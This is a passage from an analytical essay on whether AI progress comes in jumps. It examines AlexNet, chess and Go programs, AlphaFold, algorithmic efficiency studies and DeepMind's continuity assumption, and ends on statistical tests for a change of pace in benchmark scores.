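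On the raw error rate, though, no program could have been ten years ahead. Even a perfect one would have removed only the remaining 25.8 points of error. That equals 10.75 years of earlier progress, or 9.75 years ahead after subtracting the year that had passed. AlexNet's failure to reach ten years on this scale is therefore no evidence that it was ordinary. A ten-year jump was possible on the other two scales, but it required an error rate of about 9.7 percent on the logarithm or 13.3 percent on the reciprocal. In one year, AlexNet made about five years' worth of earlier progress on the logarithm and nearly seven on the reciprocal, roughly half of the eleven that a ten-year jump required.

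The bigger weakness is that the earlier trend has only two points. The table shows how far ahead AlexNet would have been if the 2011 winner had done slightly better or worse.

| 2011 winner's error rate | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 27.0% | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 14.2 years |

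Whether AlexNet counts as a jump depends on a difference of 1.2 points in one year's result. The contest's organisers also changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) still treats the results as comparable, because the size of the dataset stayed the same. But slightly easier or harder categories could plausibly have moved the winning score by a point.

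Two points are enough to show that AlexNet's gain was about four times the previous year's, but not how much the yearly gain normally varied or whether the trend was straight or curved. AI Impacts itself calls the trend's shape "entirely ambiguous". Nobody can tell from the contest alone whether AlexNet was a ten-year jump.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives later winning error rates of 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017. The error rate fell by less than 9 percent between 2010 and 2011, by 36 percent the next year with AlexNet, and by an average of 36 percent a year over the two years after that. On a logarithmic scale, then, AlexNet looks like the first year of a faster pace.

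The method can miss such a change because it recalculates the trend for every new record. Measured against the average rate from 2010 to 2012, the 2014 winner was only about 1.3 years ahead, and the later winners were less than a year ahead or slightly behind. But at the 2010–2011 rate, errors would not have reached the 2017 level until about 2038, so the field got about 21 years ahead of its old trend without a single ten-year jump.

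### Jumps in other technologies

AlexNet and computer chess were the only AI cases in AI Impacts' survey. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for all 38 trends.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Trends with any jump of ten years or more | 53% |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 32% |
| New records that were large, robust jumps | 1.4% |
| Progress that came from large, robust jumps | 14% |
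| Trends with a sharp change in growth rate | 15 of 38 |
| Of those, trends where a change coincided with a jump | 14 of 15 |

Ten events produced the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

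Some of these jumps came from steady progress that didn't show up in the record at first. Ocean liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when two British airmen flew across about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping, so their speed didn't affect the record. Once their range was long enough, those years of improvement showed up in the record all at once, a jump that AI Impacts puts at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. A graph of aeroplane speeds would have given some warning of it.

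The choice of metric mattered just as much for the telegraph. For a 140-character message, the first transatlantic cable, in 1858, was a jump of more than 2,000 years of earlier progress. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Jumps were also much more common in features that were desirable but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, than in measures of how well a product did its main job. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps in each of 16 such features, but only 0.3 in each of six performance measures. Benchmark scores seem closer to the performance measures, which would make jumps in them fairly rare. The difference fits Christiano's view that jumps happen where few people are competing, but six trends are very little evidence, and Grace leaves the effect of effort as an open question.

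### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, because sharp changes in growth often coincided with jumps. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

Part of the link between widely spaced records and large jumps comes from the formula. If growth becomes k times as fast and the next record comes T years later, that record is T × (k − 1) years ahead of the old trend. With records a century apart, growth only has to speed up by 10 percent to produce a ten-year jump. With yearly records it has to become 11 times as fast, and with monthly records 121 times. AI Impacts' series on book production has one point every 50 or 100 years and contains five jumps. AI records arrive far more often,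 so the same method will find fewer jumps in them even if progress is equally uneven.

The figure of 14 out of 15 is also not the chance that a jump will lead to faster growth. Of the twenty trends with at least one jump, six had no sharp change in growth that coincided with a jump. Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nearly 4,000 years passed before anyone built something taller.

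### Why the base rate is an upper limit

To find abrupt cases, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They then investigated those they could find data for. The 32 percent is therefore the share of promising candidates that had a large, robust jump, and the share among ordinary trends is probably lower. The 32 percent is only a rough upper limit, because the researchers studied some trends for just part of their history and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

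The percentage also depends on what counts as a separate trend. The Pyramid of Djoser broke three records for the height of structures, and the *Great Eastern* broke two for the size of ships. The 12 trends with large, robust jumps come from 9 of the survey's 21 areas of technology, so counting areas instead of trends raises the share from 32 to 43 percent.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had earlier judged jumps of more than ten years to be rare on natural metrics. In her summary, Grace says she now thinks they are more common than she did, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but the team later got better suggestions and found jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

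The later LessWrong study *observed patterns around major technological advancements* draws heavily on the same selection of cases. A commenter objected that this left out important technologies that had developed gradually, and was told in reply that the objection was basically right.

### Where the method gives odd answers

This measure can miss a jump that follows a long pause. Suppose a score had been rising by two points a year, stayed at 60 for ten years and then reached 80 in a single result. The gain equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and ten years have passed, so the result counts as zero years ahead. AI Impacts accepts this consequence of its formula. The consequence is reasonable if the flat stretch is only a gap in the data, but if researchers really had been stuck for ten years, few would still have expected the old trend to resume.

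Slow progress has the opposite effect, because dividing by a small yearly rate makes an ordinary gain look large. In speech recognition on Switchboard, for example, the error rate fell from 19.3 percent in 2000 to 16.1 percent in 2011, or 0.29 points a year, and then to 10.4 percent in 2014. The formula puts the 2014 result nearly 17 years ahead. If the best error rate in 2011 was really 14.5 percent, which a conventional system later achieved, the figure drops to about six years. Any record from 2012 or 2013 would also split the gain into smaller steps. AI Impacts excludes results where it expects earlier data to be missing, and this one should probably be excluded too.

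Judging the shape of the past trend by eye causes more trouble, because the choice can change how many jumps researchers find. Land speed records contain no jump of ten years or more if researchers fit one straight line to the whole series, but four, of between 12 and 25 years, if they divide it into several straight lines. Either choice is defensible, and AI Impacts thinks the abrupt change in the rate of progress is the more basic fact.

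The Royal Navy's ships, which have many jumps on an exponential trend and none on a hyperbolic one, are a more complicated case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* gives the hyperbola as

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. This curve rises to infinity in about 1869, so it predicts a ship of any size whatever by then. A ship launched in 1860 could therefore be at most nine years ahead, even if it were as big as a city. HMS *Warrior*, one of the navy's first two iron-hulled armoured warships, dates from that year. She was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend and about nine years ahead of the hyperbola, close to the maximum possible. The hyperbola does account for the smaller jumps of earlier decades, but it gives no reason to think *Warrior* was ordinary.

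Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, found similar problems when he measured some jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he looked at the record time for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend in travel time, but 27.5 years ahead of the trend in the logarithm of travel time. The logarithm is the better choice here because the trend in travel time would eventually have predicted negative values.

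Sempere also put the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead, compared with AI Impacts' 400. He used length instead of tonnage or weight, and counted the years until somebody built a longer ship, in 1899. This method doesn't require guessing the shape of the earlier trend, but it doesn't work for new results because it depends on what competitors do afterwards. By this measure AlexNet was at most two years ahead, since the 2014 winner made fewer than half as many errors.

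The ten-year threshold is also very coarse for a fast-moving field. If a quantity doubles every ten years, ten years of progress doubles it. If it doubles every year, ten years multiplies it by about a thousand, and if it doubles every four months, by about a billion. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, another of Sempere's studies, imagined a secret AI project costing about $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate computing power for AI was then growing, that project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. Anyone using the method on AI should report the size of a jump in years or months, not just whether it passed ten years.

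### A more random sample

Sempere tried to avoid choosing technologies for their jumps by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. The list includes candle making, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and concluded that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called the jump big in 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent.

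He then assumed that about a third of the 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump. That gives 4 out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounds to about 10. A comment on the post allows a rough check. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. Sempere had listed seven of those eight as plausible big jumps. If three-sevenths of his 12 big jumps passed the test, the share would be about 10 percent.

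That is below the 32 percent from the selected cases, as one would expect, but it is still a rough figure. With only 50 technologies, the ordinary margin of error on the 24 percent runs from about 14 to 37 percent, and Sempere warns that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. He also relied on his own judgement instead of measured trends. This let him include technologies with poor data, but someone else could easily have classified the technologies differently.

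He also estimated that technologies that jump at all have about a 1 percent chance of doing so each year, because their first big jump came after 88 years on average. That average leaves out technologies that haven't jumped yet, so it can't give the yearly chance for a technology that may never jump. For AI, he guessed a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and said he hadn't reached that number in a principled way.

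Grace would like someone to study a more random sample of trends. This would show how often jumps happen on metrics that weren't chosen for being dramatic, and whether AI has more of them than other technologies. A researcher would need to choose the metrics before seeing their graphs, then apply the same formula to all of them. For AI, the 1,079 benchmark series that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape would be a good place to start, because nobody checked them for jumps before adding them to the collection. The researcher would first have to fill in the collection's missing records.

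## Accounting for computing power, money and effort

The years-ahead formula compares a new result with an earlier trend, and that trend depends on how much people were spending at the time. Suppose a game-playing program gains 60 Elo points whenever its computing power doubles. Its developers double the power every two years, which adds 30 points a year, and their software improvements add another 30, for a total of 60 points a year. Then a rich company runs the existing program on 64 times as much hardware. Those six doublings raise the rating by 360 points, equal to six years of earlier progress. If a year has passed since the last record, the result is five years ahead of trend, although nobody has improved the program. On a graph of ratings against computing power, the same result falls on the existing trend line.

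The simplest way to separate the effect of spending from that of better software is to run the old and new programs on the same machine. But the result can depend on the choice of machine, as these invented Elo ratings illustrate.

| | Small machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2100 |
| New program | 2050 | 2500 |

The total gain, from the old program on the small machine to the new one on the large machine, is 500 points. Counting the program change first attributes 50 points to software and 450 to hardware, while counting the machine change first attributes 400 to software and 100 to hardware. Both calculations are correct. The new program is better mainly because it can use the large machine, so 350 of the points come from combining the two.

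Historians can rarely rerun old systems, so they have to plot results against inputs as well as dates, and note the training data and team size. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) does this for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It attributes half or more of the improvement in each field to computing power, which had grown 38 to 145 percent a year since 1990. But that share includes the changes to algorithms needed to use the extra power. Counting this way would give hardware most of the 350 shared points in the example above.

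### Chess

At the end of 2007, the best program on the Swedish rating list had 2935 points. A year later, the leader was Deep Rybka 3, with 3238. The top rating had risen by an average of 57 points a year since 1984, so the 303-point gain equals 5.3 years of progress at that rate. Since one year had passed, Deep Rybka 3 was about four years ahead of the trend.

The Swedish testers had also started using new computers in 2008, with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. That leaves 183 points for the new program.

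The long-run rate of 57 points a year includes the effect of earlier hardware changes, so those 183 points should not be divided by it. From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs all ran on the same kind of machine, and the top rating rose from 2709 to 2935, or 38 points a year. At that rate 183 points would have taken 4.9 years, so Deep Rybka 3 was still about four years ahead after allowing for the hardware. Two other rating lists that kept their hardware unchanged also show a large jump around that time.

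This calculation is weak because it uses the average gain from the new machine, 120 points. Deep Rybka 3 probably gained more, because it could use several cores at once. If it gained 180 points, the software was only a little over two years ahead.

The jump didn't lead to faster progress. The top rating was 3241 at the end of 2013, almost the same as in 2008. If the trend from before the jump had continued, the rating would have been slightly higher, at about 3275.

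Grace also compared chess programs on equal hardware, with the same number of processors. The best 2013 program she found was 256 points stronger than the best from 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by an average of 55 points a year between 1984 and 2018, so if 2006 to 2013 was typical, software may account for about two-thirds of the progress. Grace's own estimate for four decades of chess, based on very noisy data, is about half.

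Plotting results against inputs can also mislead. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against one another, varying only how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2000, and fewer after that. David Levy and Monty Newborn later noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs had gained 200 points for every extra level that faster hardware allowed. If hardware caused all of that gain, eleven years of work on software had achieved nothing, which Grace finds implausible. Hardware and software were both improving, so a graph of ratings against hardware makes gains from software look like gains from hardware.

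### Go

Yudkowsky compared programs that ran on very different machines when he claimed that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, examined the difference in hardware in March 2016, just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The table uses figures from his *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Graphics processors (GPUs) are chips that run neural networks quickly.

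| Program | Ordinary processors | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly under 48 | 0 | Among the best earlier programs |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3 | 8 | 64 | 5 dan, a strong amateur |
| AlphaGo, smallest | 48 | 1 | About 2200 Elo, slightly above Crazy Stone |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | Far above Crazy Stone |
| AlphaGo, largest | 1,920 | 280 | Well over 3000 Elo |

Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur level in its smallest version to professional level in its largest. Going from 1 GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings, so the gain of at least 800 points is roughly 100 per doubling. Grace reports about the same figure for Go programs in 2008, though each further doubling added less. AlphaGo therefore seems to have benefited from extra hardware much as earlier programs had, but it used far more hardware than they did.

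DeepMind also had more people. Grace's survey found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the leading Go programs, while 15 to 20 people, including some computer Go experts, worked on AlphaGo. They trained it on a large collection of games from KGS, an online Go server. Brundage suggests tracking separately what people can achieve with small and with very large resources. By that standard, AlphaGo started a new series for very large resources, and Crazy Stone remained near the top of the existing series for small ones.

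Other Go programs were also improving quickly. Facebook's program, which one or two people wrote, had improved by two or three dan in a few months. A dan is roughly one stone of handicap, and Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year, so this was two or three years of progress at the usual rate. An experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. A trend that stops in 2014 leaves out these gains and makes AlphaGo look further ahead than it was.

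Brundage also cites a 2011 forecast by the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. He was only about one year too early, which counts against the idea that nobody could have foreseen AlphaGo. But progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage admits that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

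Brundage leaves open the most important question, how much stronger AlphaGo was than its rivals on equal hardware. He thinks it was probably somewhat stronger, but nobody had run the test. His comparison with Crazy Stone uses the smallest version of AlphaGo, which had a single GPU, a severe handicap for a program built around neural networks. With eight GPUs, AlphaGo was already far ahead. Facebook's program also combined neural networks with search and had 64 GPUs, yet it played only at the level of a strong amateur. It had fewer ordinary processors, though, so this isn't a fair test either. DeepMind also reported that AlphaGo's networks could match the best earlier programs without looking ahead at all. Hardware can't explain the whole jump, and Brundage allows that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

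He had said he would be more impressed if AlphaGo could learn without human games. AlphaGo Zero settled that doubt in 2017 by doing so and becoming stronger than its predecessors. But AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another version, added to a different doubt of his because they used so much computing power in training that people who study trends in AI training sometimes leave them out as outliers.

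This history supports Christiano's explanation that AlphaGo's jump came from a large laboratory entering a small field. But the trend in hardware alone would not have warned outsiders, who could have predicted AlphaGo from it only if they knew that a company was about to devote hundreds of GPUs to a board game.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was an open problem for half a century. Since 1994 researchers have measured progress with a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers choose proteins whose shapes other scientists have just worked out but not yet published, and entrants usually have three weeks to predict the shapes. The hardest group of proteins has no detectable relation to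 any known structure.

The main score is GDT_TS:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Each P is the percentage of the chain's central carbon atoms that a prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If the percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, the score is 60. A random model scores between 20 and 30, and a prediction that scores above about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

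| Contest | Leading score |
|---|---|
| 2006 | About 35 |
| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | About 58 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | About 90 |

The first and last figures come from *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions*. The middle two come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blog post summarising an analysis by the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi. The four figures may not cover equally hard proteins, so the calculation that follows is rough.

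According to the blog post, AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was 1.8 times the recent average. The gain was 18 points, so the average was 10 points per two-year contest cycle, or 5 a year. At that rate, 18 points would have taken 3.6 years instead of two, which puts AlphaFold 1.6 years ahead of the trend. AlphaFold 2 gained another 32 points, which would have taken 6.4 years instead of two. That adds 4.4 years, for a total of six.

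The answer is very different if the trend is taken from 2006 to 2016, when the score rose by only 5 points, or half a point a year. At that rate, AlphaFold was 34 years ahead of the trend in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 was 96 years ahead in 2020. AI Impacts wouldn't count six years as a jump, but 96 years is almost a large one by its standards.

The two baselines can't both describe steady growth. If the score had reached 40 in 2016 by rising 10 points a contest, it would have been about 20 in 2012, far below the 2006 figure. AlQuraishi's essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, warns that his baseline covers only the last few contests and that the proteins vary in difficulty, so the ones around 2012 may have been harder. The longer baseline fits better with *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, which describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, with difficult proteins still intractable. But the longer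 baseline's tiny yearly rate exaggerates the jump, as happened with the Switchboard scores.

Comparing the result with a forecast made at the time avoids having to choose a baseline. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi thought the problem was not nearly solved, but that two more contests at the new pace might be enough. AlphaFold 2 needed only one. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to judge the 2020 contest, call the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) and say that AlphaFold 2's predictions were often practically indistinguishable from experimental results. So it surprised well-informed people who had already seen the first AlphaFold.

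Extra inputs explain the 2018 result better than the 2020 one. Before 2018 much of the field was already improving at contact prediction, the step of working out which parts of the folded chain touch. Researchers compare versions of a protein from many species, because two positions that tend to change together are probably in contact. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best entrant's share of correct predictions rose from 26.7 percent in 2014 to 74.4 percent in 2018, after researchers began using deep neural networks. DeepMind joined just after the field had found a method that worked. The second-placed team made about the normal gain in 2018, so DeepMind's resources could plausibly account for the remaining 0.8 of a normal gain.

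In 2020 the best score for contact prediction was practically unchanged at 75.1 percent, while the accuracy of the final structures rose by about 32 points, so better contact prediction can't explain AlphaFold 2's advance. Computing power apparently can't explain it either. DeepMind said at the time that it had trained the system on public data, using 128 cores of Google's specialised chips for a few weeks, a modest amount of computing compared with other leading AI systems. In 2021 academics released RoseTTAFold, which used similar ideas and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. That would have been unlikely if the result had depended mainly on money. The size and skill of DeepMind's team may still have mattered a great deal, but nobody has measured how much.

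The contest's ranking exaggerates the gap between DeepMind and everyone else. It uses Z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average entry, so a score three times as high doesn't mean a prediction three times as accurate. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold 2's Z-scores in 2020 were two to three times those of the next groups, which had also made major improvements. A team gets a high Z-score by succeeding where others fail, so a new method benefits more than an equally accurate version of a common one.

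### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Overall progress can look smooth even when the parts that make it up are very uneven. Grace's survey covered chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability, in which a program looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. She estimated that in many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Progress mostly came in small steps and looked fairly smooth from year to year.

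Grace compared programs in satisfiability contests held two years apart. Programs as a whole got faster by 5 to 15 percent a year, but the change varied between problems. On one measure, random problems that had taken less than a second in the earlier contest took 57 percent longer on average in the later one, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds took 88 percent less time. In chess, 14 programs took the lead on one rating list between 2006 and 2013, but two versions of Rybka produced the only large jumps that Grace thought might be real. The other changes of leader barely show on the graph.

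Grace warns that these areas probably improved faster than typical ones, since people report fast progress more often and choose problems where it occurs. She recommends treating many of the estimates as optimistic, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats this advice. She also had little information about how much effort people put in, and assumed it was roughly stable over a few years, so that a sudden improvement probably had some other cause. That assumption failed badly in the case of AlphaGo three years later.

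Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models needed about 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. They inferred this from published results, so they couldn't tell which inventions were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources more directly by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it needed. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C/f(C) to do as well, the gain is f(C).

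Most of the tested changes saved less than half of the computation. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of neural network that was standard before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the changes addressed the same problem. Including rough estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and models that use only part of their network at a time raised the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

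Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at different sizes. In each case the pre-training loss fell towards a floor according to the same type of formula:

loss − floor = a × C^(−b)

If b is larger for the Transformer than for the LSTM, its advantage keeps growing with the amount of computation. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − b_LSTM / b_Transformer)

They found such a difference, with the LSTM needing 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the size of notable models in 2023 gave the following breakdown. The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply.

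| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row shows the change from a 2020 rule, which made models too large for their training data, to DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which increases model size and training data in equal proportion.

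Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms is more "punctuated" than the smooth trends suggest. Their result also explains how one big invention can produce a smooth curve. The computing power behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63 percent a year without any further invention. Algorithms therefore appear to improve steadily when an LSTM is the baseline. When the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, a version that uses only part of the network at a time shows a constant twofold gain.

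Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² operations from experiments that began near 10¹⁶, and their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Over such a long extrapolation, a small error in b changes the result a lot. The LSTM may also have done worse because researchers have put far more effort into learning how to scale Transformers. They ran no experiments on data, which they acknowledge could matter more than they assumed, and the study stops before reasoning models.

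The target of 22,000 is uncertain too. A 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill suggests that it may be about ten times too high, because the models with better algorithms also tended to be larger. A target of about 2,200 would be less than the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues can account for, so the exact shares deserve little trust. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, since Gundlach and colleagues saw it within the range they tested and an earlier study of speech models had found the same.

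### Is progress continuous in its inputs?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, which it calls approximate continuity. The assumption does not cover progress over calendar time. If the assumption is right, developers need to prepare only for models somewhat better than the ones they have.

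The main argument for expecting steady progress is that so many people now work on general AI that the problem splits into many parts. If progress needs all the parts, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. The Transformer fits this argument poorly, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency to that one change. But much of the gain arrived gradually as models grew, which is more consistent with steady progress.

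The evidence from benchmarks is mixed. One study that the DeepMind paper cites used models trained with a twentieth of the computation to predict average scores across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Another study's predictions of the effect of ten times as much computation were off by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale. The DeepMind researchers also searched for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to scoring more than 90 percent in one step. They found only a few, and in their two examples the new model had used roughly ten times as much computation as the previous one.

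The paper allows for surprises that are small, rare or confined to one skill. AlphaFold 2 seems to have been a large jump that its computing power doesn't explain, but it could do only one thing, so it doesn't contradict a claim about general capabilities. A new training method that applied to everything would be a more serious exception. The paper mentions that Transformers overtook older networks in image recognition only when the training data went far beyond ImageNet's million or so pictures. A researcher with less data would have had little reason to expect the change.

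The strongest objection is that inputs can jump. If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of research effort could rise very suddenly. The paper illustrates this with a standard model from economics:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then I = cA, which gives

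dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

When λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, and the curve rises towards infinity in a finite time. For computer chess, the paper cites an estimate of 0.83 for λ/β, but the standard error is 0.15, so the true ratio could be 1 or higher. For several other fields the middle estimate is above 1, but the difference from 1 isn't statistically significant there either.

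The DeepMind researchers accept that automated research could well produce a large jump in calendar time, but say their assumption would still hold because research effort would have jumped first. This is consistent, but it removes much of the reassurance people want from a smooth trend, because governments and safety researchers work in calendar time. The researchers answer that AI would speed up safety research too. That would help only if developers gave enough of their AI labour to safety, and it would do little for legislatures or courts.

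The assumption is also hard to test because outsiders can estimate computing power but know much less about research effort inside companies. Someone can therefore explain almost any jump by saying that effort must have risen. A fair test would require the developer to record its inputs and predict its results before training the model.

Computing power may limit the jump. The simplest model treats capability as algorithms multiplied by computing power, so making algorithms ten times better immediately makes the system ten times as capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only with enough computing power to use them. If the two were evenly matched and automated researchers improved the algorithms tenfold overnight, capability wouldn't change at first.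 It would rise as computing power caught up, which would take about 20 months if computing power grew 4.1-fold a year. The truth is probably between the two models, in which case part of the jump would happen at once and the rest would depend on how fast companies could build data centres.

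## Testing whether the overall pace has changed

If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the first sign in the record will be a few results above the old trend. A single jump, or two or three lucky releases, would look the same. Statistical tests can distinguish these explanations, but they are slow and fairly often wrong. The best case to practise on is 2024, when progress appears to have sped up on several measures.

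### Bends, penalties and predictions

The test starts with one straight line fitted to the whole frontier series, which represents the claim that the pace has not changed. If the measure grows exponentially, as METR's time horizon does, the researcher takes logarithms first. The researcher then writes down the alternative curves before seeing how well any of them fits, because otherwise it is easy to keep trying shapes until one gives the expected answer. The most common alternative is a broken line, made of two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. A computer finds the breakpoint by trying many dates and keeping the one that gives the smallest errors.

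A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can copy the straight line by giving both halves the same slope. A better fit is therefore no evidence of a break until the researcher has charged for the extra flexibility. A common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood, the probability of the actual results under the fitted curve, k is the number of adjustable quantities, and n is the number of results. A lower BIC is better. With 17 results, each adjustable quantity adds ln 17, or about 2.8, to the BIC. A broken line has two more adjustable quantities than a straight line, the second slope and the date of the break, so it must reduce the misfit (−2 ln L) by more than 5.7 to have the lower BIC.

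Predicting later results is a harder test of a curve than fitting known ones. In expanding-window validation, the researcher fits each curve to the early results and measures its errors on the later ones, then moves one more result into the early group and repeats. Two of the earlier invented series show why this helps: 10, 12, 14, 25, 27, 29 (a jump) and 10, 12, 14, 19, 24, 29 (a change of pace). The table shows what happens when both curves are fitted to the first four years and the broken line can bend at year 3.

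| Series | Straight line's forecast for year 5 | Broken line's forecast for year 5 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 27 | 36 | 27 |
| Change of pace | 21 | 24 | 24 |

The broken line fits the first four years of both series perfectly. It is also right about year 5 when the pace really has changed, but it is nine points too high when there has only been a jump. (The straight line's perfect forecast for the jump series is a coincidence, and its forecast for year 6 would be nearly three points too high.)

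### Where to start the line

In the scores that Epoch AI used for its Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130.0, a gain of 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, has 135.8. It was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to produce long intermediate working before they answer. GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) has 161.7, a gain of 25.9 points over o1-preview in 1.61 years, or 16 points a year.

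Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, the score rose 5.8 points in twelve weeks. At the trend of 3 points a year, that rise would have taken 1.9 years, so o1-preview was about 1.7 years ahead. Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive, and its December 2025 scores give 1.4 years, so the lead was roughly a year and a half. The smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher than o1-preview and was about two years ahead of the trend on the September 2026 scores.

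On these figures, AI made a small jump in 2024 and then improved five times as fast as before, though the earlier rate is very uncertain. Epoch sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and its 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier rate could have been anything from zero to about 7 points a year.

It also depends heavily on which model comes first. The next table uses the December 2025 scores, which Epoch AI extended back to 2021, and ends each early trend at Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

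| First model | Score | Points a year until June 2024 | o1-preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 104.0 | 10.3 | 0.3 years |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 118.6 | 5.0 | 0.8 years |
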